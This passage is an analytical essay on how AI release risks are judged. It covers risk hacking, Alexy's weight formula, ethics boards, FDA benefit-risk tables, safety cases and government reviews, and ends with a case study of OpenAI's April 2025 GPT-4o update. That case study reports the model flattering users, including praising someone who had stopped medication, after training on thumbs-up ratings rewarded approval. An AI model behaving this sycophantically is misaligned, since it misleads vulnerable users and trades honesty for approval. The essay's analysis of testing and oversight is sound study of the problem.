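Gasiola and colleagues answer that courts already measure interference with rights, at least roughly. Judges decide how serious an interference is before they decide whether it was proportionate, and sometimes they award money. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. We can accept that some violations are worse than others without believing that privacy is worth €400. Gasiola and colleagues therefore prefer ranking interferences to pricing them, and they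 suggest inferring the ranking from many court decisions. They also partly agree with Yeung and Bygrave. They think an interference with the recognised core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, although a very low probability of that interference might still move the system out of the banned category.

### Risk hacking

A company has an interest in finding that its system belongs in a lower category. Because the Act prescribes no method for calculating risk, the company can choose one that gives that result. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking".

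A company can make harm look unlikely by choosing which event's probability to report. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of a disability. The company can truthfully report a 0.01% chance of harm per application. But if the tool screens two million applications a year, it wrongly rejects about 200 people, and the chance that it harms somebody is almost 100%.

A company can also understate expected harm by collecting little data. If it tests its system 300 times and sees no harm, it can report an observed rate of zero, which makes the expected harm zero however severe each harm would be. But a system that caused harm in one use out of a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, and at that rate it would cause 10,000 harms over a million uses. A company trying to avoid regulation would report the bottom of the plausible range, whereas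 a cautious one would report the top.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would make the first trick easy to see. They also warn against letting companies choose the method. Describing risk in words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a company barred from reporting a convenient number can still report that the risk is "not significant".

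### Scoring one right against another

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has gone furthest in turning judgements about rights into arithmetic. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), Alexy compares two conflicting principles with a "weight formula":

$$\text{weight ratio} = \frac{I_1 \times W_1 \times R_1}{I_2 \times W_2 \times R_2}$$

Here *I* is how seriously a decision would interfere with each principle, *W* is the principle's general importance, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores *I* and *W* as 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate and serious. *R* is 1 for facts that are certain, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those merely not obviously false. The first principle takes precedence if the ratio is above 1, and the second does if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the legislature may decide either way.

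Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, apply a proportionality test of this general kind to the AI Act. They would assess particular scenarios instead of broad categories of use, and balance the competing values in each scenario. Companies could use the result to judge whether a risk is significant or to design their own risk management.

Live facial recognition shows how Alexy's formula might work. Suppose police want to scan everyone in a railway station to find an abducted child. An assessor might judge that scanning would certainly and seriously interfere with passers-by's privacy, and that failing to protect the child would be equally serious. The assessor might also judge that life is generally more important than privacy, and that it is plausible the cameras will find the child.

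| Principle | Interference | Importance | Reliability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of passers-by | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Life of the child | 4 | 4 | ½ | 8 |

The ratio is 1, so the legislature may allow the search, as the EU's legislature did. If the police wanted to find pickpockets instead, the same assessor might score the second row as 1 × 2 × ½ = 1, which would make the ratio 8 to 1 in favour of privacy.

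The agreement with the Act gives the formula only limited support, because the assessor could easily have chosen other scores. If the assessor called the interference with privacy moderate, since each scan lasts only a second, the ratio would halve and the formula would require the search instead of merely permitting it. The result also depends on the scale. If the three levels were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the same verbal judgements would give privacy 6 and the child 4.5, and the formula would forbid the search. Alexy uses the steeper scale because he thinks rights resist interference more and more strongly as it gets more serious, but that is itself a judgement about rights. Unless the assessor adjusts for the number of people scanned, the formula also gives the same answer for 100 people as for 100,000.

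The philosopher Jürgen Habermas criticised balancing because he thought judges have no rational standards for weighing rights and so do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". A critic could add that the scores in Alexy's formula only restate an earlier judgement and make it look like a measurement. Alexy replies that people can give reasons for calling an interference with a right light or serious, and that the formula shows how those reasons lead to a conclusion, much as logic does for other legal arguments.

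That is a fair defence of the formula as a way to set out an argument. The formula can help two assessors who disagree about the railway station find out whether they disagree about privacy, the importance of life or how well the cameras work. A field test could settle only the last of these. But a reviewer who wants to know whether "serious" was the right word for the interference has to read the assessor's reasons, because the score of 4 adds no information.

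## How structured qualitative review works

Under Alexy's formula, reviewers must rely on the assessor's written reasons. Structured judgement sets rules for how people arrive at those reasons. Medical research has decades of experience with this, and its reviewers also have to weigh a possible benefit to many people against a possible injury to a few.

### Research ethics boards

In 1972 newspapers revealed that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis in order to study the disease. Two years later Congress created a commission on research ethics, which issued the Belmont Report in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission observed that "balancing" risks and benefits and finding a "favorable ratio" between them are metaphors, and that "only on rare occasions will quantitative techniques be available". It still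 wanted reviewers to be as systematic as possible, by checking a study's assumptions, keeping the probability of a harm separate from its size, and comparing the researchers' estimates with known facts.

The commissioners also held that, whatever the benefits, brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified and researchers must avoid risks the study doesn't need. Risks to the people in the study normally carry special weight against benefits to everyone else.

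American universities and hospitals apply these ideas through institutional review boards. Federal rules (eCFR) require each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest, and outside experts may advise but not vote. The board reviews the researchers' plan and consent forms, and may approve the study only if, among other conditions, the researchers have minimised the risks, the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and the choice of subjects is fair. Because a study has to meet every condition, valuable results can't make up for an unfair choice of subjects.

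The board decides by majority vote at a meeting that includes a non-scientist. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. A single reviewer can approve certain low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject one. University officials can stop a study that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it rejected. The minutes record the vote and summarise any dispute. The board can also withdraw its approval if a study causes unexpected serious harm.

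But the rules tell boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Suppose researchers test a persuasive chatbot on 200 volunteers. The board would ask whether the chatbot might distress them, but not how political campaigns might later use the method. This limit is defensible because nobody can predict the uses of knowledge well, and a board with wider powers might block research that its members merely dislike. Someone deciding whether to release the chatbot, however, mainly needs to consider those later uses.

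### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Stanford philosopher Debra Satz remarked in an email that ethics boards looked at risks to human subjects but not at risks to society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that her remark expressed a doubt he had felt throughout his career. He worked with Satz and others to design a second review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review*.

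Researchers who apply for a grant write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and what they will do about each one. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, which the panel and the researchers work out together. There is no final vote on the project's merits. The panel has power because researchers can't receive the money until they have completed the process.

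In the first year, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI used the review for its own grants. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, people the researchers should have consulted, possible misuse, and data that represented some groups poorly. All the researchers who answered a later survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Among respondents from the 16 projects that the panel had asked to make changes, the share was 67%, according to The Stanford Daily.

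The survey was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%. It also measured researchers' opinions of the review, not whether their projects did less harm. Still, the review would probably not have changed so many designs if researchers had treated it as a formality. Drawing on five years of running the process, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues recommended in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* that the National Science Foundation, a large American funder, build similar reflection into its grants.

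A panel that meets before the research begins faces Collingridge's dilemma, since it can change the project easily but knows very little about the eventual system. If a company held the review just before release instead, its staff would have a strong incentive to call the remaining risks acceptable.

### The drug regulator's table

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes decisions that more closely resemble releasing an AI system, since millions of people may take a drug once the agency approves it. Every drug can harm someone, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. Some outsiders wanted the agency to make this comparison by giving each benefit and risk a numerical weight and calculating a total.

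FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) explains why agency officials declined to use a weighted score. They thought the weights would rest on judgements that were "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complicated model would make those judgements harder for the public to see. They also thought a score best suited yes-or-no decisions, whereas the agency often approves a drug with conditions, such as a warning or a restriction to certain patients.

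Reviewers fill in a table, writing the evidence and its uncertainties for each factor in one column and their conclusions in the other. The table below applies the FDA's five factors to an invented AI counselling service.

| Factor | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Patients with depression wait six months for therapy, and some get worse | The need is serious |
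| Current options | Self-help books and a telephone helpline | Many patients get little help |
| Benefit | Symptoms eased modestly in an eight-week trial of 400 adults; nobody has studied longer use | Worthwhile while patients wait, unproven as a replacement for therapy |
| Risk | Dangerous advice in 3 of 2,000 test conversations; the rate for people in crisis is unknown | Too uncertain for unsupervised use |
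| Risk management | The service can transfer users to the helpline, which closes at night | Adequate only while the helpline is open |

A reviewer could conclude that the clinic should offer the service to adults on the waiting list during helpline hours. If two reviewers disagreed, they could see whether they read the trial differently or agreed on the facts but not on how much risk a six-month wait justifies. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) keeps this approach but merges the last two factors.

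After the FDA tried out the table on six applications in 2012, staff suggested that the main clinical reviewer draft it, a team leader add the views of other disciplines, and the senior official who signs the decision complete it. The agency doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote, and the written summary must record them and explain how the official resolved them or took them into account.

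One of the agency's examples is Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2005 after doctors linked it to a rare and often fatal brain disease. At a meeting of outside advisers in 2006, patients described how much the drug had helped them and said they would accept the risk. The advisers voted unanimously for its return, and the FDA allowed it under a restricted distribution programme. Officials learned from the testimony how much the people who would bear the risk valued the benefit, though not how often the brain disease would occur.

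Under the 2023 guidance, the FDA would reject a drug that some patients want if it would do more harm than good among patients overall and doctors couldn't identify those who would benefit. If doctors could identify them, the agency might approve the drug for that group alone. An AI developer does something similar when it offers a model only to customers it has vetted.

The first row of the table is the hardest to adapt to a general-purpose model, which has no single condition to treat. A developer would need a separate table for each major use, and another for harm to people who never chose the product. When the FDA reviews opioid painkillers, it similarly considers misuse, addiction and overdose among other people as well as patients.

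The word "outweigh" still implies a weight, and the table doesn't show how much larger the benefit had to be, so someone who prefers scores can reasonably object. But the evidence column can contain as many numbers as reviewers can obtain, and FDA slides accordingly describe the assessment as "a qualitative exercise grounded in the quantification of various data".

### Safety cases

An FDA reviewer weighs evidence for and against a drug. A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

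A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that together would establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures such as monitoring would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could, or that people should defer to other AI systems that judge it safe. As models become more capable, the first argument stops working and developers need the others, which are harder to support.

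An independent reviewer or a regulator then looks for gaps in the argument. If the evidence for a claim has another explanation, the developer has to find better evidence, add a safeguard or claim less. The case is accepted or rejected for particular conditions of use, so a case for a chatbot that can only write text would no longer hold if the developer let the chatbot run programs.

Setting out the claims can also show how fragile an argument is. If the main claim depends on five independent claims, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

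$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The main objection is that a safety case covers only the hazards its authors have thought of. They can report that they searched thoroughly and found no others, but this doesn't prove there are none, and it is weakest as evidence when the system is unlike any before it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She recommends that engineers look for ways it is unsafe instead.

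Leveson's worry is well founded even for familiar hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, although more than 40% of the hazards on their list were still marked "open". Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the engineers had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe, and that most people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

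The Nimrod's safety case failed because people prepared it badly, and a hostile reviewer might have saved the aircraft. Better review would help less with a hazard that nobody could have identified. An AI developer can allow for such hazards by keeping the safety case's claims narrow, watching for anything the case did not predict, and withdrawing the system if something unpredicted appears. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the system and the first failure is survivable.

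### How governments review their own use of AI

A few governments have written procedures for deciding when their agencies may deploy AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, for companies as well as agencies. Under it, an organisation first records why it is developing a system, who has a stake in it and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, which features of the setting will matter. Staff from several disciplines consider the expected benefits and costs, and others test the system. Managers then decide whether it achieves its purpose and whether to proceed with development or deployment.

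NIST advises stopping if severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. Otherwise it leaves each organisation to choose how much risk to tolerate and who makes the final decision, so two companies could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise its framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

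Canada's federal government relies more on numbers. Since 2020 departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers produce a score, which the department reduces by 15% if the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels, which determine how much outside review, human involvement and explanation it needs.

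Suppose a system for deciding disability claims scores 80% of the maximum for risk. That puts it in Level IV, so the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve its operation. Strong safeguards lower the score to 68%, which is Level III, and the department's most senior official can approve it. The score determines who must review the system and how closely, but people decide whether to approve it. Officials don't offset the risk score with expected benefits. They answer the questions about their own project, which gives them an opportunity for the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe, but departments must publish the results and outsiders can challenge them.

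The United States went further towards an explicit comparison. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to assess any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and not to use it unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Agencies had to support the expected benefit with measurements, or with a qualitative analysis where measurement was not feasible. They also had to consider whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The memorandum set no rate for converting benefits and risks into a common unit, so agencies had to compare the two but did not have to calculate a net benefit.

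The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025. Agencies still have to test "high-impact" AI before use, write an impact assessment, obtain an independent review within the agency and monitor the results. They had until April 2026 to comply. The assessment still covers expected benefits and possible effects on rights, but the new memorandum no longer tells agencies not to use AI whose benefits don't outweigh its risks. Instead, it requires a named official to accept the risk. A named official is easier to hold responsible than an agency, but also has more freedom, because critics can no longer object that a system failed the benefit-risk standard.

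### Scoring criteria separately

Canada's questionnaire combines very different risks in one score, using points that officials fixed beforehand. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the people responsible for a decision must choose the weights themselves. OHE, a British institute for health economics, describes MCDA in a report as "a structured group decision-making process based on decision science". European drug regulators have been more willing than the FDA to explore it.

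A group first agrees on its options and criteria. For each criterion it gives the worst option 0 and the best 100, and scores the others in between. It then chooses weights that add up to 1 and calculates a total for each option:

$$\text{total} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots$$

Here *s* is the option's score on each criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight. Suppose a welfare office could let AI decide claims automatically, let it advise caseworkers, or carry on without it.

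| Option | Speed | Accuracy | Ease of appeal | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 100 | 60 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| AI advises | 50 | 100 | 70 | 69 | 65.5 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 15 |

Either way, the office should use AI in some form. A small change in the weight given to speed would change whether the AI should decide or advise, so the group knows to spend the rest of its meeting on that choice.

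A criterion's weight should reflect how much the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. People often base it on how important the criterion sounds instead. If the fastest option pays claimants only one day sooner than the slowest, speed deserves a low weight, even though claimants need their money quickly.

The choice of criteria affects the answer, as a 2010 study of drug harms shows. The psychiatrist David Nutt and two colleagues reported a one-day workshop in which experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm in Britain. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55. Alcohol scored high largely because it harms people other than the user, and partly because so many people drink. A minister deciding where to spend a health budget might want that total, but a parent worried about one teenager would want to know the harm per user.

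Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) falls between calculation and judgement. Nobody has to put a price on an appeal, and the group can see every score. But when the scores are added up, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another, as in a net-benefit calculation. If claimants have a right to appeal, the office should first reject any option that denies it, and only then add up the scores.

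### What other disciplines notice

All these procedures depend on reviewers thinking of the right problems. Engineers tend to check whether a system meets its specification, while people trained in other fields are more likely to question the specification or to know about the setting in which the system will be used.

Economists and doctors found racial bias in software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future medical costs fairly accurately for both Black and white patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, showed that cost was a poor measure of illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those selected for extra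 help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how accurately the software predicted costs could not have revealed the error.

Fieldwork reveals different mistakes. Google researchers led by Emma Beede watched nurses in Thailand use an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. The system had performed very well on stored images. In the clinics, nurses often took photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read. Some patients whose images were rejected then had to travel to a specialist they might not have needed to see.

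Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the number of staff in each car from two to one. Federal investigators found that the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the company was depending on the employee to notice a rare event.

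Lawyers add questions about who is allowed to decide. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, which better cameras would not have fixed. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

In each of these cases, people identified the fault after the system was in use. The cases are good evidence that people outside engineering had the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that a panel would have applied it before release. The accuracy of such panels' judgements is a separate question.

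### What affected people add

Affected people can contribute only if they understand the proposal. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a full report on an AI system or a short card listing its risks, benefits and safeguards in plain language. Participants then wrote an email for or against using the system. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. But a card's author chooses what to leave out, so a panel should also have the full report.

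In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Germans to consider an invented dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides get legal advice from AI, and when they can't agree, another AI system proposes a settlement without a human judge. In June 2025 the participants described in their own words the risks and benefits of each use, and whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

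For legal advice, the researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit. Participants worried most about errors, as engineers would, then about whether the AI knew the relevant law. Their third most common worry was the lack of a human element, such as empathy, which ranked second when they considered AI for settling disputes. Some feared that courts wouldn't take AI advice seriously, that a user could get a favourable answer by describing only one side of a dispute, or that easy drafting would lead to more lawsuits. The benefits they mentioned included saving time and money, and helping people who can't afford a lawyer.

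Several of these worries would remain even if the software were more accurate. One participant hoped that AI would give poorer people better access to the law, while another expected AI to favour those who already knew how to use it. Both could be right, and a developer that measured only the quality of the advice would miss the second effect. A legal aid office could respond by offering training or keeping human advisers available. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that, for now, AI should supplement existing legal services, not replace them.

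Longer lists of risks did not make people reject the systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant that benefits outweighed risks, the average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling disputes. The EU's AI Act classes AI that settles disputes as high-risk, but not AI that advises citizens. The similar ratings suggest that regulators should look harder at legal advice, where an error can lead someone to give up a good case before any judge sees it. The law may still be right to treat the two differently, since a judge's error binds people in a way that bad advice does not.

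The survey is a limited guide to decisions. It covered one country and a fairly mild dispute, and participants typically spent 15 minutes on it without discussing their answers with anyone. People who believed that AI is fair were more likely to accept the risks, whatever they thought of the German courts, so some answers may reflect a general opinion of AI more than the specific case. A review panel can use such answers to find risks it has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat an average of 3.3 as the public's consent, particularly not as the consent of the tenants who would lose their homes if the system got the law wrong.

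## Whether experts or measurements judge better

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since the 1940s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. In this research, clinical prediction means that a person reaches a conclusion by thinking about the facts of a case, alone or with colleagues. The term also applies outside medicine, for example to the judgements of parole boards and release committees. Statistical or mechanical prediction applies a fixed rule to the facts, so the same facts always give the same conclusion.

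In a 1943 study with the usual design, Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting new students' grades at the University of Minnesota. A formula used only each student's rank at school and aptitude test score, while counsellors had both of those plus other test results and an interview. The formula's predictions had a correlation with actual grades of 0.45 among men and 0.70 among women. The counsellors' predictions had correlations of 0.35 and 0.69, so the interview and extra tests did not make them more accurate than the formula.

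Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the same university, collected up to 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the experts did better in only one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which favour the formula because it is cheaper and easier to check. The formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were more experienced.

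One reason is that people are inconsistent. They tire, give too much weight to vivid details, and treat identical cases differently on different days. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the past judgements of individual clinicians, and most of the formulas then diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas used only what the clinicians already knew, but applied it the same way every time.

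### Reviewers who disagree

Panels are inconsistent too. Lee Green and colleagues needed approval from the ethics board of each of 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics to run one observational study, which they had designed to qualify for a quick form of review. They reported in 2006 that 10 boards gave it the quick review, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Patients and local rules vary between clinics, but hardly enough to explain such different decisions.

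The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tested their own reviewers in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If each paper had a correct verdict, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed, so at least 13% of verdicts were wrong. Seven years later, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence found no relation between the reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were cited, but they found that the reviewers had been fairly good at recognising weak papers. The second finding is mildly encouraging for a release panel, whose main job is to recognise bad candidates.

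Using fixed questions, requiring written reasons, and averaging scores that reviewers gave separately should all reduce this kind of disagreement. None of these helps if all the reviewers make the same mistake.

### When the formula has the advantage

A formula needs many past cases, an outcome people can identify clearly, and predictors with a known connection to that outcome. Sarbin had all three, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has few past releases to learn from, and each of those models was different. People may also disagree about whether the outcome was good.

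Statistical methods can predict poorly when the outcome is rare, even with plenty of cases. Large's *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* found that patients in high-risk categories had nearly five times other patients' odds of suicide. But about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide during an average follow-up of five years, and more than 40% of the deaths were among patients in the lower-risk groups. Predictions in newer studies were no better than in older ones. A hospital could use such categories to decide which patients to examine more closely, but not to decide who is safe.

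Experts may also do badly where formulas do badly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it only where the environment is regular and they have had long practice with prompt feedback. Someone who tests chatbots all day quickly learns which tone irritates users, but gets almost no feedback about which tone harms a lonely user over six months.

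Meehl allowed one kind of exception, for cases where an expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain man goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that experts would find such exceptions too often, and wanted them to override formulas rarely. But Grove and Meehl noted in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that in most of the few studies in which experts did better, they had information that the formula lacked.

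The research mainly compares ways of combining information. It gives little reason to ignore a person who has noticed something nobody measured, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff tested such updates before release.

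| Test | What it measured | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to stored questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and the quality and personality of its chat | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | The users at risk were not malicious |
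| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | The users liked the new version |
| Spot checks | The impressions of experienced staff who talked to the model at length | Some testers noticed something, but their concern was vague |

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of honest or useful advice. The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

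OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) finds this easy to understand in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores. Models that feel strange are also common, and a tester can spend hours unsure whether anything is wrong.

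The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them. Others got praise for absurd business ideas. On Sunday night OpenAI, which later called the launch "the wrong call", changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

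### Why a thumbs-up could not reveal the harm

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings work well for broken code, because the user soon finds out that it doesn't work. They are less reliable for flattery, because it misleads the same user who rates it, and the user gives the rating before anything has gone wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people each describe a bad business plan, and 500 would give a thumbs-up to an honest answer while 700 would give one to a flattering answer. An A/B test would record flattery as a 20-percentage-point improvement, although it leaves more people likely to lose their savings. Repeating the test with a million people would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, because more data reduces random error but doesn't change what a thumbs-up measures.

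OpenAI had made the problem worse by using the same signal in training. The update added a reward for answers that users would rate highly, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so it partly measured whether the model had learned to win approval, as OpenAI had trained it to do. Lambert quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Independent raters would remove some of that bias, though they can also favour flattering prose.

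A/B tests also have trouble detecting rare harms. Nobody at OpenAI was counting users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in April 2025, but the company later estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show them. In a test with 100,000 people on each version, that would be about 70 people in each group. If the new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the company could easily mistake the increase for chance, because two groups using the same version would differ by that much about one time in four. Among 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people.

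### What emerged later

OpenAI's account described its own mistake. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the update, known internally as HH, had beaten other candidates in A/B tests partly because people who used it were more likely to come back each day.

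They also contradict OpenAI on whether the testers named the problem. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If that is right, the testers did name it, and OpenAI had already instructed its models to avoid it in its published guidelines. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their formal reports. Georgetown Law was still asking in July 2025 who had approved the launch and what the company had known about the risk.

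The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which its chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company didn't go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI knew about the flattery by then, and accepted some of the harm to keep those gains.

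The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH, which OpenAI released despite the testers' objections, was in use for only a few days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, died two weeks before HH was released. Most of the reported harm concerns GPT-4o in general, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI monitored the model over many months than of whether it was right to overrule the testers on one launch.

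The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. These people may be at risk, but the figures don't measure how many ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill without it, and some may have got useful help. OpenAI also made the estimates after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they can't show whether the April update made anyone worse.

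Courts have settled little so far. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, and a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product, which would put it under stricter liability rules, or a service, as OpenAI argues (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued in October. They present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

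Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a related claim about the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. It alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI disputes its liability. The cases could still help people who study release decisions, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order the company to hand over its testers' messages.

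### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It said it would act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to its testers' conversations with the model.

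There seems to be no public record of OpenAI stopping a launch on these grounds since then. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release, and staff could have fixed a faulty candidate before anyone had to block it. But outsiders can't check whether the company kept its promise. The promise also doesn't specify how strong an impression must be, or how many testers must share it, to stop a launch.

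Pressure in the other direction has continued. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and flattered people less, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who said that month that a popular candidate model felt wrong would have been arguing against a numerical target.

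### How much one miss proves

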